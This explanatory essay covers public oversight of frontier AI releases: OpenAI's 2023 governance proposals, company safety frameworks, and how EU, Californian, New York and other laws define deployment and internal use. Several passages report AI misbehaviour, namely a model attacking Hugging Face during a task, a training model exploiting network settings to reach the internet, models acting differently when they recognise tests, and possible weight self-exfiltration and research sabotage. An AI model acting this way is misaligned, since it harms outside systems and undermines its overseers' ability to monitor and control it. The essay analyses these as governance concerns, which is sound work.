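# Public oversight of decisions to release the most powerful AI systems, and how it differs from oversight of their development

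## What release means and where the call for public oversight came from

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A handful of companies build such models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Each company decides in stages who may use a new model, starting with its own researchers and sometimes ending with anyone in the world. Development covers the design, training and testing done before the model is used for ordinary work. Internal use comes next, when the company's staff use the model in their work. Release is the decision to make the model available to people outside the company.

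By default, the company that built a model also decides whether to release it. In May 2023, three of OpenAI's leaders wrote that such decisions needed strong public oversight for the most powerful systems, but admitted in the same paragraph that they did not know how to arrange it.

### From training run to open weights

OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI also writes separate rules for the stages. Guidelines it proposed in September 2026, for example, covered one kind of training but not internal or external deployment, The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A finer division helps in judging oversight, because within each stage there are changes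 in who can use a model and who can see what it does.

A company trains a model before releasing it. Computers first adjust the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model predicts text well. Reinforcement learning, a form of trial and reward, then shapes how it does tasks. During training, only researchers use the model, and they keep it in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment that almost nobody outside the company can see into. The company can stop a training run or discard the result at any time, and outsiders face no consequences as long as the sandbox stays sealed.

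Sandboxes have failed to contain AI models. In July 2026 an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, an open-source platform, while trying to complete a task, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On 20 September another model, then in training, exploited a flaw in network settings to gain limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI has also built a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

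Testing overlaps with training because developers examine successive snapshots of a model, and outsiders may first get access at this stage. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI gave more than 100 external red teamers (testers who try to provoke harmful behaviour) several months with such snapshots. Together they spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries, as the company reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The company can end red teamers' access at will. They examine the model rather than work with it, so their access is part of development, although legal definitions differ on this.

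Testing cannot settle how a model will behave, and some evidence about a model comes only from use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, and that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. In one OpenAI study, models prone to "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test instead of the task) heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what most people would guess.

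Internal use starts when employees give the model practical work. IT之家 reported that OpenAI employees may connect it to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. The main worries then become that data will leak or that the model will evade security limits. OpenAI monitors every internal deployment in which the model uses tools, but outsiders learn about internal use only if the company tells them. Managers can quickly take the model away from staff, but they cannot recall leaked data and may struggle to trace everything the model has written into the company's code.

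The first step that counts as release is giving access to trusted partners, meaning selected outside organisations. The partners see how the model performs on their own work, and the company can monitor their use if it hosts the model. The general public may learn very little. Revoking access is simple because the users are few and known. OpenAI treats the choice of users as a safeguard in itself, arguing that trustworthy people will not use the model to cause severe harm.

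Public access extends use of the model to anyone with an account, through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to it. The weights stay on computers that the company controls, so it can monitor use, refuse requests and switch the service off. Large numbers of independent researchers can now probe the model's behaviour, though they still cannot see its training data or the company's records of use. Withdrawing the model does not undo what users have already done with it, and businesses that built products on it will object.

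In an open-weight release, a company publishes the model's weights. Anyone can then run the model on their own machines and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. The company no longer sees how people use the model and cannot withdraw it. Under OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), publishing the weights of an existing model can call for a new assessment, and testers preparing for such a release should try retraining the model as an attacker might.

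A company doesn't have to take a model through all these steps. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because it wanted more time to meet its own safety standards. The steps that a company can most easily reverse are the hardest for outsiders to see, so an authority that relies on what is publicly visible will usually act after the easiest point to intervene.

### The post of May 2023

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief executive, president and chief scientist, published *Governance of superintelligence* on 22 May 2023. By superintelligence they meant future AI systems dramatically more capable than even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest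 corporations of the day.

They first asked for some coordination among the leading developers. Major governments could set up a project that existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree, with the backing of a new organisation, to limit how fast capability at the frontier grows each year.

They modelled that organisation on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, which International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* dates to 1957. An international authority would oversee any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, limit how widely a developer deployed a system, and set how securely the developer had to keep it. OpenAI's leaders had some hope that the idea was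 workable because computing power and energy use could be tracked. Companies would begin by adopting parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries could then implement it. The agency would concentrate on existential risk, the danger to humanity's survival, and leave issues such as what an AI may say to each country. OpenAI had already called for a regulatory agency at a US Senate hearing, as The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* noted at the time.

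The remaining proposal was to find a technical way to make a superintelligence safe, which the authors called an open research question.

They then limited the scope, arguing that companies and open-source projects should remain free to build models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits. They judged the risks of the systems of 2023 to be in line with those of other internet technologies, and feared that applying the same standards to weaker systems would draw attention away from the dangerous ones. After setting out this exemption, they wrote that control of the strongest systems, and any decision to deploy one, "must have strong public oversight". They wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the "bounds and defaults" for AI systems, with individual users free to adjust behaviour inside those bounds. They wrote, "We don't yet know how to design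 such a mechanism", but promised to experiment. Brockman, speaking in San Francisco at about the same time, said that OpenAI was looking to Wikipedia for inspiration, according to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power*.

The passage mixes two mechanisms, an agency and a democratic decision. The agency could inspect an effort that has not yet released anything and could also limit deployment, so its powers cover development as well as release. The democratic decision concerns how systems behave towards their users, which overlaps with matters just excluded from the agency's remit. Neither mechanism clearly settles who approves or refuses a particular release. The sentence on oversight did not apply to anything on sale in 2023, and whether it applies to the frontier models of 2026 depends on a threshold that was never specified.

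OpenAI had made more concrete proposals in an earlier post about preparing for AGI. It said that efforts like its own should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems and, at some point, perhaps to independent review before training them. It wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, may judge a model safe to release, or should pull a model from use. It also wanted major governments to have insight into training runs above a certain scale, and the public to be consulted on major decisions. Under these proposals, development, release and withdrawal are separate decisions, each with its own standard.

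On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed evolving limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They also wanted developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards at successive capability thresholds. Altman added that society would have to decide how much smarter than people it was comfortable with AI becoming, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The two men favoured setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. The Greek outlet InfoCom noted in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that they had not settled how the limits would be enforced or what role governments might have. It also reported that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published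 perplexity figures, which come from the company's internal code. On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for legislation on risk assessment, independent testing and oversight, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

### The company's own policy as the default

Where no public mechanism exists, the company decides whether to release a model under a safety policy it wrote itself. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In an update on its voluntary commitments before the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described the framework as a "living document" that guides safe deployment. Other developers have comparable policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, lists features that recur in them, including conditions for halting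 development, a timetable for tests, some form of internal and external accountability, and a procedure for revising the policy. METR cautions that each policy is distinct.

The April 2025 version of the OpenAI framework shows how such a decision is made. The company tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to such harm, and "Critical" if it opens a route with no ready precedent. Staff run automated tests on each covered model and send a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the planned safeguards are sufficient,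 then makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can approve or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the outcome.

A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards against severe harm before deployment and security controls during development. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

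OpenAI gives outsiders a small, discretionary role. It has third parties test a model only if it thinks the case warrants it, and only "when available and feasible". For major deployments, it publishes test results and its reasoning, though it may redact or summarise both. It also reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

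GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the GPT-6.1 Astra that OpenAI later held back, strained this arrangement. On 7 August 2026, after finding that the model might reach Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. By 18 August it was revising the framework itself. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and set out stronger safeguards for release. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level, and the changes it announced added protection. Still, the same company tested the model, owned the standard, began rewriting it while the release was pending, and made the decision.

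Laws have started to affect these policies. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and with the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. According to this document, the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks and may define catastrophic risk differently.

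### Five features of public oversight

A careful company policy can produce good decisions. Oversight becomes public only when somebody who answers to the public holds the decision, under conditions that others can check. Five features make up the test:

1. Authority. A public body has the legal power to permit, restrict or stop a release, and the company cannot overrule it.
2. A known standard. The body decides by criteria that it has published in advance and that the company cannot change.
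3. Access to evidence. The body can obtain the model, the test results and the relevant records without depending on the company's selection.
4. Published reasons. The body explains its decision in public, leaving out only what secrecy or safety requires.
5. A means of challenge. A developer that meets a refusal, and people who would bear the risk of an approval, can contest the decision before someone other than the original decision-maker.

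OpenAI's framework has the second and fourth features only in part, because the company publishes its criteria and reasoning but can rewrite the criteria and redact the reasoning. As a means of challenge, the framework gives employees a way to raise concerns inside the company.

Independent evaluators can supply some of what is missing, but this does not make the oversight public. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements that allow Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is far more evidence than outsiders usually get, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had announced.

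*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the terms for Apollo, which show the limits of a private arrangement. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only once OpenAI has formally attested to it or Apollo has established it independently. These are serious protections for honest reporting, but a report cannot stop a release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists a protocol for resolving disputes, but because it is part of a private agreement, it gives members of the public no standing to contest the company's decisions.

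## Why release might need a public decision, and the case against

An outside evaluator can warn that a release looks dangerous, but it has no power to prevent one. Giving a public authority that power would take a commercial decision away from the company that built the product. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Releasing some models creates serious risks for people who did not choose them.
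2. The developer profits from release and judges for itself whether its model is safe enough.
3. Some releases cannot be undone.
4. The limits on what a system may do are partly questions of value, which technical skill does not settle.

If all four hold for a model, a body that answers to the public should decide whether to release it.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an early paper to argue that self-regulation would probably not be enough and that governments might have to license the release of frontier models, and perhaps their development too. It based this argument on three technical problems: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, safeguards on a widely used model can fail, and models can spread quickly to people no regulator can reach. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every contributor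 endorsed every claim.

### Testing the premises

Bystanders bear some of the risk. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of severe software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Criminals could use such a model to attack a hospital, and the patients could not protect themselves by declining to use it. But the patients would benefit if the hospital's engineers used the model to repair the flaws first, so withholding it also puts bystanders at risk. Many ordinary products endanger bystanders, and governments often rely on fines and lawsuits to keep the makers careful, which works when a company can pay for the damage. The risk to bystanders therefore matters most to the case for a public decision when the harm would be too large for any later payment to make up for.

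Developers admit that they judge the risks of their own systems. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing risk. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a set of proposals for governments, states that self-assessment is not enough. Both companies had another reason to keep launching products, because they were preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, according to The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*.

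A company with a conflict of interest may still decide well. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and developers have a reason to be careful because they might not survive a disaster they caused. The conflict also supports independent testing more strongly than a government veto, since a private auditor could provide the second opinion. But Anthropic warns that developers may shop around for the least demanding evaluator. A public body might not judge better either. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that regulators often lack the information they need to weigh complicated trade-offs. Anderljung and colleagues feared that an agency without enough expertise would be more prone to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates.

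How hard a release is to reverse depends on its kind. Nobody can recall published weights, and even weights shared with a limited group can escape. In February 2023 Meta invited researchers to apply for access to the weights of its LLaMA model. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms, as Anderljung and colleagues recount. A company can switch off a model it hosts, but other people may have copied some of its abilities by then. In March 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to train LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, using sample answers from another OpenAI model. Their copy seems to have fallen short of the original, but the most advanced models of the time cost tens of millions of dollars to create. Irreversibility is a strong reason to require approval before an open-weight release. For a hosted model, it may justify only a power to order withdrawal,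 unless vast harm could occur before anyone noticed.

How much risk is acceptable is a question of value. An engineer can estimate how much a model would help attackers and defenders, but has no special authority to trade one against the other. Anderljung and colleagues point out that nearly every attempt to block harmful uses of AI also hinders good ones. They cite American polls in which support for requiring a regulator to pre-approve certain AI systems was 52% in January 2022 and 70% in a later survey. These polls don't show where people would set the limits, however. There are also questions of value that a government should stay out of. OpenAI's leaders, for example, wanted to keep decisions about what an AI may say away from their proposed international agency. The need for value judgments therefore supports a public choice about how much danger to tolerate, but not official vetting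 of a model's opinions.

The case for a public decision is therefore good where a release could cause catastrophic and irreversible harm, and much weaker elsewhere. Anderljung and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They would require licences only for the riskiest activities, where the evidence points to large-scale harm and other rules look inadequate, and they thought that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers more than the danger justified.

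### Why control release and not training

The four premises do not explain why the public should step in at release in particular. One reason is that release is easy to see. A company that sells access to a model has to tell customers it exists, so an agency can impose duties at release without first searching for hidden training runs.

Governments also have experience controlling products at the point of release. Drug companies may sell a medicine only after proper testing, and Anderljung and colleagues found that a licence to release a model would resemble existing regimes more closely than a licence to develop one. Amodei prefers a comparison with aircraft. He wants frontier models to go through technical tests and audits, and the government to block or reverse the release of any that fail.

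Leaving training unregulated lets researchers work freely, including on safety. Anderljung and colleagues worried that heavy rules would burden work on making AI reliable and so worsen the problem the rules were meant to solve.

Finally, nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills can appear abruptly. Anderljung and colleagues cite modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, though they acknowledge that researchers dispute what such jumps mean. An authority that had to approve a training run in advance would have to rely on a forecast of the model's abilities, whereas one that reviewed a finished model could test it. Developers can later retrain a finished model on new data or connect it to a search engine, and either change may give it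 abilities that the original tests missed. A decision to permit release would therefore need revisiting.

### Objections and replies

**Harm can occur before release.** METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that testing a model before release does nothing to catch misbehaviour during training or internal use, when a model might sabotage research or copy its own weights to computers outside the company's control. METR added that developers who build models in secret put the public at risk without its knowledge or consent. The objection that people bear risks they did not choose therefore applies before release too. In 2026, models from several companies broke into outside systems during testing.

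Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons why a licence for release might not be enough. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Companies use new models internally and test them with paid workers, which blurs the line between development and deployment. A company may also never intend to release a model widely, because it can sell inventions made with it instead.

These arguments imply that the stages before release need rules of their own. They don't remove the case for controlling release, since a public launch still puts the model within reach of far more people, some of whom intend harm. METR draws a comparison with research on dangerous pathogens, where scientists must take strong security measures long before anyone deploys the technology. OpenAI accepts part of the argument in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law. It acknowledges that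 evaluations triggered by release may not show governments how capabilities are developing, and recommends periodic independent assessments that would also cover highly capable models in internal use.

**Withholding a model leaves its power with the company and any state officials who gain access to it.** In its early post about preparing for AGI, OpenAI argued that wide access would decentralise power and let more people contribute ideas. Amodei worries that a state could use powerful AI to infer the intimate details of every citizen's life from widely available information, or to command automated weapons that would obey unlawful orders where trained soldiers might object.

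Lehane replies that public rules would reduce the concentration of power, because accountable standards and independent checks would replace private rule-making. That is a fair answer about who writes the rules, but it doesn't address who can use the model. A company denied permission to release a model could still use it for its own research and pull further ahead of everyone else. The current system has the same problem, because companies already withhold models when they choose. An authority could reduce the problem by publishing its reasons for each refusal and restricting internal use, but those restrictions would extend its powers well beyond release.

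**Society learns from gradual release.** OpenAI argued in the same post that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes are relatively low. It added that most expert predictions had been wrong so far, which makes it difficult to plan without experience. There is good evidence that users discover things developers miss. For instance, users found that language models solve problems better when told to reason step by step. Years after GPT-3's launch, one user noticed that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Anderljung and colleagues quote Amodei as saying that a developer must deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of what it can do.

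But learning from deployment only makes sense while society can recover from the mistakes. OpenAI set a similar limit, writing that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. Staged release preserves much of the benefit, because an authority can permit limited access, study the results and then decide whether to widen access. The OpenAI blueprint proposes clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, which would let minor updates go out without one. Still, during a review, defenders go without a useful tool and most outside researchers cannot examine the model.

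**In the United States, publishing a model may be protected speech.** The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission before publication. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that developing, deploying and using AI involve many kinds of protected expression. It fears that a president could use safety powers to punish a company whose model he considered "too woke". The objection looks stronger for open weights, where the developer publishes a file that anyone can study, than for a hosted service that carries out tasks for a customer.

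One reply is to keep the power narrow. Anthropic would limit it to biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that makes those dangers worse. Developers could challenge a decision in court, and the agency could not favour or penalise a company on unrelated grounds. Such a law should be easier to defend because it would address what a model enables people to do, not the opinions it expresses. Much of the Cato Institute's criticism concerns officials who can act without a specific statute, set criteria, published reasons or a route of appeal. A narrow law could fix that, even if it left open the constitutional question of whether weights count as speech.

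**A country that delays may lose ground to rivals.** At an event on 8 October 2026, Republican congressman Brett Guthrie doubted that anyone could enforce a worldwide pause, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. He warned that China would carry on and might overtake the United States. Democratic congressman Ted Lieu agreed that slowing development was not an option.

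This is a much better argument against a pause than against control of release, because a company can continue its research while it waits for permission to release a model. Release can even help foreign competitors, who may train their own models on a better model's answers, a technique known as distillation. Anthropic wants developers to have channels for reporting distillation. Lehane adds that a technical lead will matter little if people do not trust the technology enough to adopt it.

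A company could still lose customers and revenue during a slow review, so the timetable is important. The OpenAI blueprint would set a legal deadline for evaluations and let the developer release its model without penalty if the agency missed it. This would protect companies from an idle or overworked regulator, but the models that are hardest to assess would be the most likely to be released unassessed.

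**Strict rules may protect the companies that already lead.** NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reported that critics close to the White House accuse the laboratories of seeking rules that would preserve their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that even a competent regulator can strengthen incumbents, and suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations comply.

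The leading companies propose to exempt small developers. Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Thresholds like these should spare start-ups and most university researchers. But a serious challenger would face the full cost of compliance just as it began to compete with the leaders.

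### How the positions have moved

OpenAI now asks for binding law, but for less public power over release than its leaders proposed in 2023. Their proposal was for an international authority that could restrict how widely a developer deployed its strongest systems. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would instead have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, evaluate the most capable models before public release. These evaluations would be compulsory once CAISI had the staff and expertise, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". CAISI would recommend safeguards. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would disclose how it had responded to the findings.

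On 9 September 2026 Lehane called for mandatory national regulation and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. NDTV described this as a reversal by a company that had resisted regulation. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, some of which it had previously declined to support. That month it backed a federal proposal to require third-party safety reviews of AI companies' technology, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Lehane still presented the June blueprint as the path to a federal law, and he did not propose giving CAISI a veto.

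Anthropic first supported disclosure laws and later called for a government power to block dangerous AI releases. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company could not tell what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, and that early legislation might have created pointless duties while missing the real dangers. It therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety practices. By June 2026 he thought the risks had arrived and asked for binding rules. The plan went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic was more tentative in its framework than Amodei was in his essay. The framework offers several ways to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, including fines, and suggests that policymakers could begin with a lighter version.

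In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review, and the government then imposed export controls on Anthropic (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The controls barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public altogether, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes the outcome as a de facto licensing scheme. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to obtain approval. These critics have different politics but make a similar complaint, that the government was exercising a power over release without a law that defined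 it. The Cato Institute does not oppose all safeguards against AI risks, but it considers limits on the government equally urgent.

Campaigners for a pause think control at release comes too late. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Some people in the industry are also alarmed. According to NDTV, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced in 2026 that he was quitting and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards self-improving AI.

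In 2023, OpenAI's leaders rejected a permanent halt to the development of superintelligence. They expected it to become cheaper to build each year and the number of developers to keep growing. Stopping it, they thought, would require something like global surveillance, and they doubted that even this would work. By September 2026 the company accepted that development might sometimes have to slow or stop, but it had no agreed standard for when. Guthrie and Lieu favour a different safeguard. According to MeriTalk, Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let companies build models but require them to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down certain systems.

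## Deciding where development ends and release begins

A law that controls release but not development has to define when development ends and release begins. Most existing definitions come from product safety law, which takes effect when somebody supplies a product. That works for a toy, which does nothing until a child has it, but an AI model can do valuable and risky work for months before its developer supplies it to anyone. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. He also cites METR's finding that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

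### The words that trigger duties

The EU AI Act has two main triggers, both defined in *Article 3*. The first is "placing on the market", which means "the first making available" of an AI system or general-purpose model on the Union market. Making available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The second is "putting into service", which means supplying a system "for first use directly to the deployer or for own use in the Union". A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system for non-private purposes.

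Under the Act's wording, a company can place a model or a system on the market, but can put only a system into service. A model becomes part of a system when a developer adds what it needs to do a job, such as an interface and access to tools.

In the EU AI Act's first recital, an introductory paragraph explaining the law's purpose, the European Parliament and Council listed development among the activities they wanted to regulate, but two research exemptions in Article 2 exclude much of it. One covers systems and models that a company builds and puts into service specifically "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other covers "any research, testing or development activity" before a company places the system or model on the market or puts it into service, though the Act still applies to testing in real-world conditions.

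A code of practice, which developers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply with the Act, applies earlier in a model's development. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, "along the entire model lifecycle", and to continue developing or using a model only if they find those risks acceptable. But the code applies only to models that the Act already covers, as Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. A company preparing a model for the European market must therefore start its checks early, but the code may not apply at all to a model it never releases.

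California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, uses a single word, "deploy", for release. The text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines it as making a frontier model "available to a third party" to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model.

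Some of SB 53's duties begin before release. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a large enough model, and from then on it must report critical safety incidents to the state. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they review risks when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". They send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. An earlier draft would have made developers disclose these assessments to the public, but an amendment removed that requirement, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

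New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended act closely follows California's law in many respects. Shortly before the amendments became law, Kwon and Casper quoted nearly identical provisions on deployment and on extensive internal use.

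New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In the version that Kwon and Casper read, large developers must register with the Department of Financial Services before developing, deploying, or operating a model there. A company could therefore come under the law by training a model in New York, even if it never releases the model.

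The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines deployment as releasing a system or providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer". Every developer of an advanced system would have to give the Department of Energy the system's code, training data and weights on request, even before release. The bill would also prohibit developers from deploying a system unless they comply, but Kwon and Casper observe that this ban would not affect a company that never deploys its system.

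China draws its line later than the others. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 expressly excludes companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. It is less clear whether the measures cover a service sold only to selected businesses, because those customers may not count as the public.

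### Three gaps around internal use

Kwon and Casper compared how four frameworks, as they stood in January 2026, would treat a system used only within the company that built it. The frameworks were the EU Act together with its code, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the federal bill. An internal system can be riskier than the version customers receive because staff often use "helpful-only" models, which developers have not trained to refuse harmful requests, and may let them change the company's code or launch training runs. Because the comparison is based on legal texts, it can show where a company could argue that a duty does not apply, but not how often companies make that argument or whether a court would accept it.

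The scope of the rules is unclear because neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use. The threshold could depend on how many employees use a model, how long they use it, or how heavily the company relies on the results. Until somebody settles this, each developer can decide for itself when its researchers' experiments have become extensive use.

A second gap is that the laws rely on checks at particular moments, while internal systems change all the time. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the system may have quite different abilities, although the company considered each change too small to report. The EU code handles such changes better than a fixed timetable does because it requires an updated report when a model's capabilities change materially, but the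 company still judges whether they have. Kwon and Casper describe California's internal-use summaries as quarterly, but SB 53 also lets a developer choose "another reasonable schedule" if it informs the state in writing.

Regulators also cannot see what companies run internally. After a release, customers complain, researchers publish tests and journalists write about failures. Internal use produces none of this evidence. Kwon and Casper point out that a regulator needs information about a system to establish that the law covers it, but often has no power to demand that information until it has done so. New York's register would identify the developers but not the systems they run internally. In Europe, the code requires a detailed Model Report only when a developer places a model on the market. For an internal model, the authorities would mainly see a high-level description of the company's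 safety procedures and reports of serious incidents.

Legal changes since January 2026 have made little of this out of date. New York's amendments define a large developer by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. That affects who must comply more than when. The amended law also gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so the department might be able to define "extensive use" itself. California has no comparable fix under way. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to three definitions every year, but those definitions determine which models and developers the law covers, not what counts as deployment or "extensive use". In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still treated the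 detail required in safety frameworks as a choice for California to make.

The EU also amended several parts of its AI Act in July through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but left the research exemptions and the definitions of both triggers unchanged. The argument over internal use therefore still depends on the original wording.

### Whether the EU Act covers internal use

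Pistillo first published his analysis in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. It is easiest to argue that the Act covers internal use in the case of AI systems. Suppose a Californian developer gives engineers in its Dublin office an internal coding assistant. It has apparently supplied a system "for own use in the Union", and the Act's definition of a system does not distinguish employees from customers. Article 2 also covers deployers in the Union, and foreign companies whose systems produce output for use there. The Act could therefore apply even if only Californian staff used the assistant, as long as colleagues in Dublin worked with the results.

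However, covering the system may not achieve much. The Act's most demanding rules for systems concern uses it classes as high-risk, which may not include writing code for AI research. The duties designed for systemic risks apply to general-purpose models, but only when a company places them on the market. Whether those duties cover a model that no outsider receives therefore depends on whether such a model can count as placed on the market.

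Pistillo sees two ways to reach that result and finds the one based on recital 97 more persuasive. Under that recital, if a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Developers usually have to connect a model to code, tools and data before it can do much internal work, so most serious internal use would count as placing the model on the market.

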